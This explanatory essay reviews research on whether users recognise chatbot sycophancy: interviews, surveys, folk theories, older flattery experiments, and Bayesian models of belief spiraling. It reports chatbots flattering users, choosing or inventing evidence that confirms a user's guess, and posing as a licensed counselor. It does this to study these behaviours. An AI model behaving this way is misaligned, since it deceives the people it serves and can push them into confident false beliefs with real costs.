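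Some participants missed patterns because they considered praise and agreement normal for a chatbot, and others because they paid attention only to whether it had answered the question. Some trusted the chatbot more than their own judgment. Participants' ratings of their own AI knowledge were not clearly related to whether they recognized the patterns, though a sample of 34 could easily be too small to detect a relationship.

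### Whom people blame

Shi and colleagues also asked participants who was responsible, and the answers depended on the scenario. When a chatbot posed as a licensed counselor, 22 blamed the company, eight the model, two the user and two nobody. When a chatbot gave dubious academic references, 13 blamed the model and 11 the company. In the flattery scenario, six blamed the user, and one explained that users "just blindly trust" the model.

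Participants who noticed a pattern and considered it deceptive often blamed deliberate design. Those who missed it or thought it was normal more often blamed the model or the user. This matters for user oversight because people who blame the company have a reason to complain to it, while people who blame themselves are more likely to decide to be careful next time, which doesn't change the chatbot for other users.

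### What people think a chatbot is

In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research asked 2,301 US adults what they believe chatbots do. According to *How do people think AI works?* (2026), a reanalysis of their data, 45% thought that a chatbot looks up the exact answer in a database, and 21% thought that it follows a script of prewritten responses. The correct description, that it guesses which words should come next from patterns it has learned, was chosen by 28%. Regular users did no better, with 44% choosing the database and 27% the correct answer. Some respondents were probably guessing, but those who do believe that chatbots look up answers have little reason to suspect flattery, since the result of a lookup shouldn't depend on who is asking.

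Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025), in *From tools to thieves*, collected nearly 12,000 metaphors for AI from Americans between May 2023 and August 2024. The most common were a tool (10%), a brain (10%) and a search engine (9%), while 4% compared AI to a mirror and 2% to a friend. Over those months, comparisons to computers, search engines and mirrors became less common, and comparisons to teachers, friends and assistants became more common. Automated scores for how human and how warm the metaphors made AI seem rose by 34% and 41%, respectively. Someone who thinks of a chatbot as a friend may see its praise as kindness.

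Surveys provide less evidence on whether people expect neutrality. In June 2025, Verasight's *Americans are split on whether generative AI is neutral* surveyed 1,000 US adults and found that 35.4% called generative AI a neutral tool, 38.7% said it was not neutral and 25.9% were unsure. But the "neutral" option included the statement that everything depends on how people use the tool, so someone could choose it because they think the answers are impartial or because they think people are responsible for what they do with them. No representative survey seems to have included a direct question about whether people expect a chatbot to agree with them.

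Two other studies come closer to users' experience. Imagining the Digital Future (2025), a US research center, surveyed 500 American chatbot users and found that 21% had felt manipulated by the model, though this could include pushy product recommendations as well as flattery. For *What 81,000 people want from AI*, Anthropic invited users of its chatbot Claude to be interviewed by a version of Claude in December 2025, and 80,508 took part. Asked how AI could develop in ways that went against their values, 10.8% raised sycophancy and 26.7% raised unreliability. One American said that Claude had reinforced their inaccurate view of problems in their family and should have been more critical.

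The participants in Anthropic's study volunteered, and Claude sorted their answers into categories. The question didn't mention flattery, so the 10.8% indicates how many people thought of it unprompted. Many of the others may have known that chatbots flatter but worried more about jobs or privacy.

### Four theories of the cause

In Reddit posts, interviews and surveys, users express four main folk theories that bear on flattery. Some think chatbots flatter because their training rewards answers people approve of, some think companies chose flattery to hold users' attention, and some think the chatbot mirrors their own prompts. Others see the chatbot as a neutral machine and so don't expect it to flatter them.

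Suppose four people, each with a different theory, ask a chatbot whether to put their savings into a friend's restaurant, and each gets an enthusiastic yes. If people look for flattery mainly where their theory leads them to expect it, their theory can help predict which flattery they will notice. The predictions below are inferences from this assumption, not findings. Real users may also hold several theories at once, as DeVito and colleagues noted of social media users.

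Some Reddit users explain that human raters gave higher marks to answers that affirmed their views, so the model learned to affirm people. This theory is the closest to the research, and most experts in the survey by Ye and colleagues agree with it. Other users blame the text that models learn from, reasoning that people generally prefer agreeableness to accuracy, but this explanation leaves out training on human ratings (RLHF).

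A person with this theory should suspect the yes about the restaurant even though no company stands to gain from the investment. They should also notice agreement on dull factual questions, since the same training shaped those answers. But they may miss flattery that comes as disagreement. Cheng (2025) points out that a model can contradict a user who says "I think I did something wrong" and still tell them what they want to hear. Someone watching for agreement could mistake this for independence. They may also suspect flattery too often, because the theory casts doubt on every yes and offers no way to tell which ones are deserved. The theory also gives them little reason to blame themselves.

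Many Reddit users believe that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable to keep them engaged and attract subscribers. This theory appeals to people who have seen how social media companies compete for attention. Companies do have an incentive to make models flatter users, since *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* found that people trusted and preferred sycophantic models. But the incentive doesn't prove that the flattery was deliberate, because training on users' approval can produce it without anyone planning it. One user cited what they said was GPT-4o's system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. The prompt included an instruction to match the user's "vibe" and tone, which is a design choice but not an instruction to agree. OpenAI also withdrew the April update, which shows that too much flattery can be bad for business.

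Someone with the business theory should be good at catching opening compliments, invitations to keep chatting and anything that resembles a sales pitch. In interviews by Shi and colleagues, nearly twice as many people recognized product recommendations as recognized flattery, which fits this prediction, though the two scenarios also differed in other ways. The theory should be less useful when the company has nothing obvious to gain. The investor may trust advice about a friend's restaurant because they can't see what OpenAI would get out of it. They may also trust a short, sober endorsement, or a model that runs on their own computer and requires no subscription. If they notice flattery, they will probably blame the company.

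According to the mirror theory, a chatbot reflects whatever the user brings to it. One Reddit user argued that someone with contradictory inputs should expect a yes-man. Prompts do matter, and Noshin and colleagues cite research showing that conversational context often increases sycophancy and that users' hints sway models. But the user's words can't be the whole explanation, because developers can change how much a model flatters people who make similar requests. Anthropic reports that after it added new training data, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 when people asked for relationship guidance.

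People who believe the mirror theory should see at once why a chatbot agreed when they asked, "This restaurant is a great opportunity, isn't it?" They should also notice when answers change with the wording of the question. But if they had asked neutrally, they would probably take a yes as an honest opinion and miss any flattery that training produced without a hint from them. They are also the most likely to blame themselves, as participants in a problem-solving experiment did when they blamed their own prompting for bad answers. The self-blame in the interviews by Shi and colleagues was different, because people there faulted users for trusting the answer, not for how they had asked.

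Some Reddit users hold a version of this theory in which everyone's habits shape the chatbot. One user suggested that their own taste for affirmation caused the irritating flattery other people received. People's choices can influence later models through training, but one person's preference would have very little effect on anyone else's answers.

The theory that a chatbot is a neutral machine is also partly true. As Germani and Spitale argue, a language model has no purpose of its own in praising anyone. But its answers can still be biased. One participant in the study by Shi and colleagues overlooked this, calling a possibly biased suggestion "objective fact" that left no room for manipulation.

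The investor who sees the chatbot as a neutral machine will probably miss the most flattery. They would treat its yes as a calculated result, as the woman in the flattery scenario would have treated her place in the top 1–2%. They may notice a contradiction, or praise that seems too lavish for a machine, but will probably call it a malfunction. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) describes related findings by Rapp, Di Lodovico and Di Caro. When ChatGPT produced nonsense, experienced users treated it as an error and carried on, while novices saw it as the model acting on its own. Treating flattery as an error keeps people from reading intentions into it, but could also lead them to expect a one-off problem when the next answer will be biased in the same way. If the restaurant fails, the investor may blame themselves for leaving out an important fact.

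A better theory of why chatbots flatter therefore won't always make someone better at noticing flattery. A person who understands RLHF may overlook flattery that a suspicious customer would catch, and the reverse can happen too. Researchers could test these predictions by asking people for their theory first, then having them sort sycophantic answers from non-sycophantic ones. The test would need to include different forms of sycophancy, since an overall score could hide differences in which forms people notice.

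### Users who want validation

Some people recognize flattery and like it. Shi and colleagues counted 25 people as recognizing the flattery in their study's IQ scenario, and 8 of them still preferred the flattering answer. One participant said this kind of flattery was "manipulating you, just not in a bad way". Because these users don't mind the flattery, they won't act as a check on it.

The most serious case for validation comes from people in distress. Noshin and colleagues found Reddit users who said that ChatGPT's affirmation had helped them recognize abuse, manage mental health crises or get through autistic meltdowns, and some credited it with saving their lives. A self-described mental wellness practitioner valued answers that told people it took immense courage to seek support. Another user compared ChatGPT's manner to "unconditional positive regard", which the psychologist Carl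 Rogers considered essential to therapy. Noshin and colleagues conclude that eliminating sycophancy entirely may be misguided and that chatbots should adjust their agreeableness to the situation.

Many of these users have few alternatives. In *I had nobody to turn to* (2026), a study of LGBTQ+ people's use of chatbots for advice, one transgender participant said that looking for affirmation elsewhere could be long and disheartening, and could even expose them to transphobia within the LGBTQ community. Other participants disliked having a "yes man" and worried that it would never question their behavior. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that about one in ten US adults uses chatbots for emotional support. In Anthropic's interviews, 16% of people mentioned emotional support as a benefit, most of them from experience. A man in Argentina described using AI at 3 a.m.,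 when his wife was asleep and his psychologist unavailable, to get through the wait for his medication to take effect.

One reply is that much of what these people value is warmth rather than sycophancy. Under the test that Li, Barry and colleagues proposed, telling a frightened person that it took courage to ask for help usually counts as ordinary warmth. Rogers's positive regard means accepting a client as a person, and a therapist can do that without agreeing that the client's sister is plotting against them. Developers could therefore remove much of the sycophancy and keep the warmth.

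Another reply is that people in distress are also most at risk when a chatbot fails to challenge them. One Reddit user with health anxiety complained that ChatGPT worsened the anxiety by supplying illness statistics on request. Another described people who withdrew from friends because ChatGPT kept telling them they were right. Users often know about these risks. In Anthropic's interviews, people who valued emotional support from AI were three times as likely as others to fear becoming dependent on it. One South Korean user talked to Claude instead of to a friend during a strained period and lost the friend.

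People's preferences don't settle whether flattery is good for them either. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, 500 people talked briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who did tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the other participants to say that it gave the most useful advice. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), people rated an objective chatbot lower than a standard one for respect, satisfaction and trust. Feeling understood matters a great deal to someone who is suffering, but a person who feels better after a conversation can't easily tell what a more candid answer would have done for them.

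These replies work well against sycophancy in general but less well in particular cases. A woman who has left an abusive partner and asks whether she did the right thing may need to hear a clear yes. A man who has cut off a friend over a minor slight may describe it in much the same terms, and the same answer could harm him. The chatbot has only the user's account in both cases, and the man probably believes what he says.

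## Older experiments on flattery from people and from computers

Psychologists have run experiments on flattery since the 1960s, at first on flattery between people. They call the broader behavior ingratiation, which Roos Vonk's encyclopedia entry *Ingratiation* defines as anything a person does to be liked by someone else. Tactics include praising people, doing them favors and showing interest in them. Whether an act counts depends on the motive. For example, helping a friend study for an exam is ingratiation if you do it because you want to borrow their car afterward.

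If Germani and Spitale are right that language models have no purpose, a chatbot can't ingratiate itself in this strict sense. But many of the experiments measured how praise affects the person who hears it, and that effect may not depend on the source's purpose.

### The person flattered and the bystander

Edward Jones, whose 1964 book shaped the field, argued that people usually ingratiate themselves to get something, such as a date, a loan or a raise. Vonk explains that this makes the behavior easy for onlookers to spot. When an employee gushes over the boss's ideas, colleagues can see that the employee depends on the boss, so they suspect a motive, but the boss tends to be less suspicious. Jones saw the two as unwitting conspirators. The employee gains goodwill, the boss feels admired, and neither has much reason to examine the exchange.

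To study this difference, researchers have some participants receive praise while others watch. Jones, Stires and colleagues compared the two groups in *Evaluation of an ingratiator by target persons and bystanders* (1968), as did Vonk in *Self-Serving Interpretations of Flattery* (2002). According to Rogers, Sezer and Klein in *Too Naïve to Lead* (2023), Vonk's work showed that people who receive flattery find the flatterer more credible, while observers are more likely to suspect cynical motives. This is puzzling because both hear the same words and the target usually knows at least as much about the situation. The proposed explanation is that targets want to believe the good things they hear about themselves.

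In 13 studies with 4,612 participants, Rogers and colleagues examined how observers judge people who are flattered. Observers who saw a leader grant a favor to a flatterer often concluded that the leader had naively believed the flattery, and they thought the leader less competent. The researchers suggest that observers expect any savvy person to share their skepticism. But a leader may see through the praise and grant the favor anyway. Similarly, someone who reads a friend's chat with a chatbot may wrongly assume that the friend didn't notice the flattery.

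Bystanders may also be harsher without being more accurate. In *Observing flattery*, Chan and Sengupta examined how people react when someone else receives a compliment that seems sincere. HKUST (2016), the Hong Kong university where the research began, gives the example of a shopper who hears a salesperson tell another customer, "You have fantastic fashion sense." The shopper may think well of the salesperson on reflection, but has a quick negative reaction from comparing themselves with the other customer. In signal detection terms, such a bystander may have a lower threshold for calling praise flattery but no better sensitivity. An experiment that shows only that bystanders like flatterers less can't distinguish a lower threshold from better sensitivity unless it also includes praise that the target deserved.

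### How much flattery achieves

*Impact of Ingratiation on Judgments and Evaluations* (Gordon, 1996) combined the results of many earlier experiments. Ingratiation had a small positive effect on how people rated someone's performance and a significantly larger one on how much they liked the person. The effects depended partly on how transparent the ingratiation was and whether the person judging was its target or an observer.

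*Political Skills which Increase Income*, an article that summarizes Gordon's figures, gives the number of studies as 69 and the effects as 0.31 for flattery, 0.23 for agreeing with someone's opinions and 0.05 for doing favors. These effect sizes are Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages measured in standard deviations. If ratings follow a bell curve, a d of 0.31 means a randomly chosen flatterer would get a better rating than a randomly chosen non-flatterer about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if flattery had no effect. This advantage is modest, although a chatbot can flatter the same user every day.

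The article also reports that flattery worked less well when its target saw through it, though it still had some effect. Outside the laboratory, the average effect of ingratiation was negative, perhaps because flattery in real workplaces was more obvious. A commenter on the article points out that in Gordon's tables, the setting no longer predicted the effect once transparency was taken into account. This seems to count against another explanation, that flattery works on strangers but loses its effect on colleagues. If obviousness is the reason, regular chatbot users might become harder to flatter as they learn the chatbot's stock phrases, but only with flattery that uses those phrases.

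### Flattery that people see through

Chan and Sengupta looked more closely at transparent flattery in *Insincere Flattery Actually Works* (2010). They distinguished an explicit attitude, a person's considered judgment, from an implicit attitude, a quick, automatic feeling for or against something. HKUST describes one of their studies, in which 55 students read a blatantly flattering leaflet from a fictional department store. The researchers measured the students' instant and considered responses to the store. Three days later, they asked the students again what they thought of the store and whether they intended to shop there.

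On reflection, the students discounted the compliments because the store obviously wanted their money, but their favorable first reaction persisted. According to the abstract quoted in the American Marketing Association's *Even Phony Flattery Helps Close Deals*, this implicit attitude influenced what followed more than their explicit one did.

A person can therefore recognize flattery, correct for it on reflection, and still like the flatterer more. The evidence is fairly thin, since it comes from 55 students who judged an imaginary store and had nothing at stake. Other marketing research suggests that flattery can make a salesperson seem less trustworthy and customers less willing to buy. Liking a store is also different from believing what its leaflet says about one's taste, and a chatbot user is more likely to be harmed by believing the flattery than by liking the chatbot.

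### A computer that flatters

Fogg and Nass (1997), in *Silicon sycophants*, tested whether flattery works when it comes from a computer. They used a method that Johnson and Gardner (2005) describe in *Effects of Team-Based Computer Interaction*. Researchers take a finding about how people treat each other, replace one of the people with a computer, and repeat the experiment. Here, "people like people that flatter them" became "people like computers that flatter them".

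Forty-one people worked with a computer on a cooperative task and received one of three kinds of feedback from it. One group received sincere praise for their work. The flattery group received praise that they knew had nothing to do with how well they had done. The third group received generic feedback. Compared with the generic group, people in the flattery group reported that they were in a better mood and had performed better, and they rated the interaction and the computer more favorably. The sincere-praise group responded much as the flattery group did.

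The most worrying result for chatbot users is that these participants rated their own work more highly than people who had received no praise rated theirs, even though they knew the praise contained no information about it. Fogg and Nass had in effect told them at the start that the praise was flattery, so the experiment shows how a computer's flattery can affect people who know about it, but not whether they can spot it themselves.

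The study was too small to establish that flattery works as well as sincere praise. With about 14 people in each group, it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 1.1 standard deviations, which is more than three times the average effect of flattery in Gordon's analysis. It could easily have missed a smaller but still considerable advantage for sincere praise.

In *Sincere praise and flattery*, Fujiwara, Ishibashi and colleagues (2023) did find such an advantage. In their experiment, 34 Japanese students searched for a letter T among Ls, and after each attempt one of three colored cartoon faces gave feedback. The sincere face said "Excellent! Nice" after a fast answer and "Excellent! But slow" after a slow one. The flattering face said "Excellent! Nice" at either speed, and a control face showed only a row of Xs. The students had 90 practice attempts to learn which face did what,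 then did 144 more in a brain scanner.

The 31 students with usable data recognized the flattery, rating the flattering face highest on how flattered they felt. Compared with the control face, which came with a row of Xs instead of words, the flattering face still made them happier and they liked it more. This is a weak comparison, because people may simply prefer words to Xs. Sincere praise scored higher than flattery on both measures and produced a stronger response in the right nucleus accumbens, a part of the brain involved in reward. But neither kind of praise produced a reliably stronger response than the Xs in the reward areas the researchers examined.

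Other replications had mixed results. Johnson and Gardner report that in their earlier experiment with Wiles, people with a lot of computer experience tended to believe a flattering computer, felt better for it and rated its performance more highly. Inexperienced people did not show this pattern. Most people in an informal survey had expected the reverse, reasoning that experienced users would see the computer as a tool. But the role of experience remains uncertain. In Johnson and Gardner's later experiment on teamwork with computers, differences appeared only after they split 60 students by experience, and splitting such a small sample can produce chance findings. *Virtual Bystanders in a Language Lesson* cites another replication, by Lee, in which flattery improved people's impressions of a computer and their ratings of its performance.

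### Whether people still treat computers socially

Fogg and Nass's experiment belongs to a research program called Computers Are Social Actors (CASA), which holds mainly that people automatically apply social rules to computers, even when they deny that computers deserve such treatment. Several later experiments challenge this view. Aharoni and Fridlund (2006) found that people tried harder to appease or engage an interviewer they believed was human than a computer interviewer. Shechtman and Horowitz also report in *Media Inequality in Conversation* that people behave differently with computers than with other people.

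The most direct challenge is Heyselaar's *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (2023). It repeated a 1994 study in which a computer taught people facts about American culture, tested them and praised its own teaching. Participants then rated the computer, either on the same machine or on an identical one next door. In the original, with 10 people in each group, the average rating was 5.6 on the same machine and 4.5 on the other, a difference that looked like politeness toward the computer. With 132 participants, Heyselaar found an average of 5.7 in both groups.

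Heyselaar concludes that people treat technology socially only while it is new. But Heyselaar acknowledges that participants today may assume that computers share data, so they may have been polite on both machines. Both scores are close to the "polite" score from 1994, which fits this explanation, though comparing students from different countries almost 30 years apart is risky.

Researchers still disagree about what this implies for chatbots. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* (2026) predicts that people will keep responding to chatbots socially because they are new and give much richer social cues than a desktop computer. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) notes that the early experiments typically involved a single session with a machine that followed fixed rules. The old results could understate the effect of flattery from a chatbot that, for example,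 remembers a user's divorce and praises how they handled it.

Flattery may also work on people who don't treat the computer socially. The students in Chan and Sengupta's study responded to flattery in a printed leaflet, which isn't a social partner. A failure to replicate politeness toward computers therefore doesn't mean that praise from computers has no effect.

### Why knowing doesn't stop it

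Flattery may work because people who are busy with a task or a conversation don't stop to ask whether praise is sincere. Inattention may well explain why they miss flattery in everyday life, but it can't fully explain the experiments. Fogg and Nass's participants knew that the praise was baseless, and Fujiwara and colleagues' students had plenty of practice in telling the faces apart, yet both groups still responded to the flattery. Chan and Sengupta's results suggest a smaller role for attention, in which a pleasant reaction comes first and thinking corrects only part of it.

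Politeness might also explain why people rated a flattering computer more highly, since they feel obliged to return a compliment and might give a generous rating without meaning it. But it doesn't explain well why they rated their own performance more highly, or why the students felt favorably toward a store they had encountered only in a leaflet.

The wish to think well of oneself explains more of the results. It predicts that flattery will impress bystanders less, because the praise isn't about them, and that it will work best on people whose self-image needs support. Medical Economics reports that in Chan and Sengupta's research, flattery had a stronger effect on students who had criticized themselves and a weaker one on those who had practiced self-affirmation. In the study by Fujiwara and colleagues, the more students generally sought praise, the less they favored the sincere face over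 the flattering one (a correlation of −0.42).

Rogers and colleagues suggest that people don't question flattery because it matches their good opinion of themselves, which would make confident people the easiest to convince. Chan and Sengupta's findings instead suggest that people who feel bad about themselves have the most to gain from praise. Both could be right if confident people are more likely to believe a compliment, while insecure people are more likely to feel better after one they don't believe. A chatbot user who has just lost a job might know that "you handled this brilliantly" is flattery and still be moved by it.

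### Two predictions for chatbots

If the difference between targets and bystanders also holds when the flatterer is a chatbot, someone who reads a conversation afterward should notice more flattery than the user did, because praise such as "courageous and well thought through" is about somebody else's plan and doesn't affect the reader's self-image.

Outside readers may have less of an advantage with chatbots than with human flatterers. Vonk says that bystanders notice flattery because they can see what the flatterer stands to gain, and a chatbot has no obvious personal gain, such as a raise. Readers would have a motive to suspect if they believed that companies use flattery to keep subscribers, but not if they thought of chatbots as neutral machines. Readers who share the user's opinions may also feel validated by the chatbot's answer. A wife who reads the chatbot's praise of her husband's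 conduct in their quarrel will probably call it flattery whether or not he deserved it. To find out whether outside readers are more accurate, researchers would have to show them and the users the same answers, including some with deserved praise, and compare how well each group distinguishes flattery from deserved praise as well as how much of the flattery it catches.

The older experiments also suggest that users who see through a chatbot's flattery may still be affected by it. A user might dismiss "brilliant question" as a verbal habit and still leave the conversation fonder of the chatbot and surer of their own ability. Comparing users who flagged an answer as flattering with users who didn't would be a poor test, because those who flagged it may have been more skeptical to begin with. Researchers could better test this by following Fogg and Nass, telling a random half of the praised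 users that the praise is baseless, and comparing both halves with users who received a plain answer.

This second prediction is best supported for open praise, which is what the experiments with computers tested. Chatbots also agree with their users, and Sun and Wang (2026) vary praise and agreement separately in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*. Agreement can be harder to recognize as flattery than a compliment, and a user who takes it for an independent opinion has no reason to discount it.

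## Mathematical models of users who do and do not suspect flattery

A user who takes a chatbot's agreement for an independent opinion will treat it as evidence. Researchers have used mathematical models to work out how this affects the user's beliefs over a long conversation. The users in these models aren't vain and make no calculation errors. If they still end up with false beliefs, vanity and carelessness can't fully explain why real people do.

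The imagined users reason by Bayes' rule. After seeing some evidence, they give each hypothesis a probability proportional to

probability before the evidence × probability of that evidence if the hypothesis is true.

Barking next door makes it more probable that the neighbors have a dog, because barking is more likely if they do. But this reasoning is reliable only when people are right about how the evidence reached them. Barking is poor evidence if the neighbors play a recording whenever someone asks whether they have a dog.

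### Evidence made to fit the user's guess

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, treat sycophancy as a bias in how a chatbot picks its examples. A user who has seen data d₀ gives each hypothesis h a probability p(h | d₀). The user then tells the chatbot one hypothesis, h\*, picked at random according to those probabilities. An impartial chatbot ignores h\* and reports an example drawn from the world, while a sycophantic one reports an example, d₁, that the user would expect to see if h\* were true.

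The user assumes that d₁ came from the world and updates by Bayes' rule:

p(h | d₀, d₁) = p(d₁ | h) × p(h | d₀) ÷ S

Here S is the sum of p(d₁ | h′) × p(h′ | d₀) over every hypothesis h′. It is the probability the user had assigned to seeing d₁.

To find the average result, Batista and Griffiths weight the result of each possible example by how often the sycophantic chatbot produces that example. Users name each hypothesis with probability p(h\* | d₀), and the chatbot then draws an example from it, so this frequency is also S. Multiplying by S cancels the division by S and leaves p(d₁ | h) × p(h | d₀). The probabilities p(d₁ | h) of all possible examples add up to 1, so the total is p(h | d₀), the belief the user started with, and users learn nothing on average.

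In an invented example, a thousand users each think there is a 70% chance that a supplement improves sleep. A report favors the supplement 60% of the time if it works and 40% of the time if it doesn't. When the users consult a sycophantic chatbot, 700 say that the supplement works and 300 say that it doesn't. The chatbot gives a favorable report to 60% of the first group and 40% of the second. Those 540 people raise their estimates to about 78%, the other 460 lower theirs to about 61%, and the average stays at 70%. An impartial chatbot would have raised the average to 71% if the supplement worked and lowered it to about 68% if it didn't.

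Each user still grows more confident. Someone who has reached 78% is more likely to say next time that the supplement works, and so to receive another favorable report. If the conversations continue long enough, about 700 users will become almost certain that it works and about 300 almost certain that it doesn't, whatever the truth is.

The exact cancellation depends on users naming each hypothesis with a probability equal to their belief in it. If all 1,000 had instead named the hypothesis they favored, their average belief that the supplement works would have risen to 71% even if it was useless.

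### The rule-discovery experiment

Batista and Griffiths tested the idea on a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960. People see the numbers 2-4-6 and try to discover the rule behind them. Wason's participants tended to guess a rule that was too narrow, such as even numbers that go up by two, and then test it with numbers that fit, such as 8-10-12.

In the new version, the rule was that all three numbers had to be even, and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 supplied the examples. In each of three rounds, the 557 participants saw a sequence, guessed the rule, and rated from 0 to 100 how likely their guess was to be correct. The chatbot had different instructions in each of five groups.

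| Chatbot | How it chose examples | Participants who found the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Random | From a fixed list of even numbers, whatever the guess | 29.5% |
| Disconfirming | To fit the rule but contradict the guess | 14.1% |
| Agreeable | No instructions on examples, but told to make participants feel intelligent and correct | 11.8% |
| Confirming | To fit both the rule and the guess | 8.4% |
| Default | No special instructions | 5.9% |

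Confidence rose by 9.5 points on average with the confirming chatbot and by 5.4 with the default one. It fell by 20.6 points with the disconfirming chatbot and by 56.8 with random examples. Most people in every group were wrong, so losing confidence was usually the right response.

The gap between random examples and default GPT-5.1 is large and very unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference in discovery between the confirming and disconfirming chatbots could be due to chance. In the random group, 16.1% of participants gave no final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% in the confirming group, and those who left may have been the most confused. It is also uncertain whether the default chatbot was being sycophantic in the usual sense. Batista and Griffiths suggest that it may have interpreted a participant's guess as a request to check it, and so offered examples that fit.

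Even participants on guard against compliments would have had little to notice, because the chatbot misled them with selective evidence. The sequence 8-10-12 does follow the rule, and it misleads only because the chatbot left out sequences like 2-8-14. People discovered the rule no less often when the chatbot was told to praise them than they did with the default chatbot. PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* describes separate experiments in which one-sided facts likewise did the most to make attitudes more extreme.

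### A conversation in four steps

Batista and Griffiths's chatbot sometimes contradicts the user by chance. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) model a chatbot that can always find something to support what the user just said. They wanted to explain delusional spiraling, in which long conversations with a chatbot leave people dangerously sure of outlandish beliefs.

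Their example is a woman who doesn't know whether vaccines are safe or dangerous. In the model they are safe. Each round of her conversation has four steps:

1. She states one of the two views, choosing each with a probability equal to her current belief in it.
2. The chatbot privately draws two facts, such as the result of a study and a news report about a child's reaction to a flu shot. Each fact has a 3/5 chance of pointing toward the truth and a 2/5 chance of pointing away from it.
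3. The chatbot reports one fact. With probability π, the sycophancy rate, it gives whatever answer most strengthens the view she just stated, and invents one if necessary. Otherwise it picks one of the two facts at random and reports it truthfully.
4. She updates her belief by Bayes' rule, and the next round begins.

The chatbot doesn't know whether vaccines are safe and isn't trying to persuade her of either view. It only follows what she says.

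A naive user assumes that π is 0. She thinks an answer that points to danger has a probability of 3/5 if vaccines are dangerous and 2/5 if they are safe, so each such answer multiplies her odds on danger by the ratio of the two, 1.5. An answer that points to safety divides them by 1.5. If she starts at even odds and hears n more answers for danger than for safety, her odds on danger become 1.5ⁿ to 1. A lead of one answer takes her from 50% to 60%, a lead of six takes her to 92%, and a lead of twelve takes her to 99.2%. Chandra and colleagues call it a catastrophic spiral when a user reaches 99% confidence in the falsehood, since she might then cancel a vaccination appointment.

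Her own statements help to lead her there. If π is 0.5, half of the answers follow whatever she says, and the other half point to danger 40% of the time. Once she is more than 60% sure of danger, the next answer is more likely than not to push her further, and a single misleading answer at the start is enough to bring her to that point. If π is below one-sixth, there is no such tipping point, and she goes wrong only after an unlucky run of misleading answers. *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti, 2026) found a similar threshold in a version of the model where belief changes continuously. In that version, the strength of the feedback is how much the chatbot echoes the user multiplied by how much the user likes flattery, so there is no feedback if either is zero.

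Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of up to 100 rounds for each of 11 values of π. Even an impartial chatbot (π = 0) leaves a few naive users 99% sure of the falsehood, because the facts it happens to draw can mislead. With these settings, the share is at most about 0.8%. The rate was significantly higher at π = 0.1 and rose to about half at π = 1, where the answers no longer depend on the facts. Konigsberg (2026), in *The Sycophancy Externality*, reran the model with 50 rounds and found that 44.5% of naive users became deluded at π = 0.8.

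Chandra and colleagues also simulated a chatbot that gives random answers instead of flattering ones, to separate the effects of sycophancy from those of unreliability. It misled some naive users, but always fewer than a sycophantic chatbot with the same π, because its errors didn't depend on what the user said.

They then barred the sycophantic chatbot from inventing anything, but it could still choose the more welcome of its two facts. When the woman says that vaccines are dangerous, there is a 64% chance that at least one of the two facts supports her, compared with 40% for a fact picked at random. Far fewer naive users spiraled, but the rate was still significantly above the baseline from π = 0.1 upward. With ten facts to choose from, the chatbot could find one that supported her more than 99% of the time.

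### A user who suspects the chatbot

An informed user knows how the chatbot works but not how sycophantic it is, π. She first treats every value of π from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After each answer, she revises her belief about vaccines and her estimate of π together.

If the user knew that π was 0.5, an answer agreeing with her claim that vaccines are dangerous would multiply her odds by only 0.8 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.14, because a flattering chatbot would have agreed anyway. She would need 35 such answers in a row to become 99% confident in the claim. An answer that contradicted her would still count in full, because a flattering chatbot wouldn't have given it.

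In the simulations, informed users, who suspected flattery, spiraled far less often than naive ones at every level of sycophancy. In Konigsberg's version, fewer than 0.2% of them were deluded at the end. When π was high, they typically worked out that the chatbot was unreliable, and their confidence that vaccines were safe stayed near 50%.

Suspicion didn't remove the effect, though. With a chatbot that could invent facts, informed users spiraled significantly more often than the baseline when π was between 0.1 and 0.5. The rate of spiraling fell when π was 0.6 or higher. Moderate sycophancy was the most dangerous to these users because it is the hardest to detect.

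The model's numbers help explain this. The table shows how often different chatbots would agree with the woman when her claim is true and when it is false.

| Chatbot | Agrees with a false claim | Agrees with a true claim |
|---|---|---|
| Impartial | 40% | 60% |
| Flatters a third of the time, may invent | 60% | 73% |
| Always flatters, true facts only | 64% | 84% |
| Always flatters, may invent | 100% | 100% |

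A chatbot that flatters a third of the time agrees with a false claim exactly as often as an impartial chatbot agrees with a true one. A woman who keeps saying that vaccines are dangerous therefore cannot tell whether she is talking to the flatterer or to an impartial chatbot in a world where vaccines really are dangerous. She could find out by saying that they are safe, because the flatterer would agree 73% of the time and the impartial chatbot in that other world only 40%. But she says this less often as she becomes surer that vaccines are dangerous. She would detect a chatbot that agrees with everything much sooner.

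The third row shows why flattery is harder to detect when a chatbot selects true facts than when it invents them. Even if it flatters at every opportunity, a chatbot limited to true facts has to contradict the user when neither fact supports her view, and each contradiction makes it look honest. Chandra and colleagues found that this chatbot did more harm to informed users than the one that invents facts. The rate of spiraling was significantly above the baseline from π = 0.2 and kept rising with π, so the flattery never became too blatant to work.

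Chandra and colleagues compare the result to Bayesian persuasion, an idea from economics in which a prosecutor can raise the conviction rate even though the judge knows the prosecutor's strategy. This helps explain why awareness may not be enough, but the remaining harm to informed users in the simulations was small. The researchers argue that it would still matter among a billion users.

Konigsberg also argues that informed users protect themselves but not the people they talk to. In an extension of the model, each user later spends ten rounds telling a friend what she believes the evidence looks like. When π was 0.8, friends of naive users ended up 9.8 percentage points less sure of the truth than they would have been with an impartial chatbot, and friends of informed users ended up 9.4 points less sure. Konigsberg attributes this to friends discounting extreme opinions but accepting moderate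 ones that are slightly biased.

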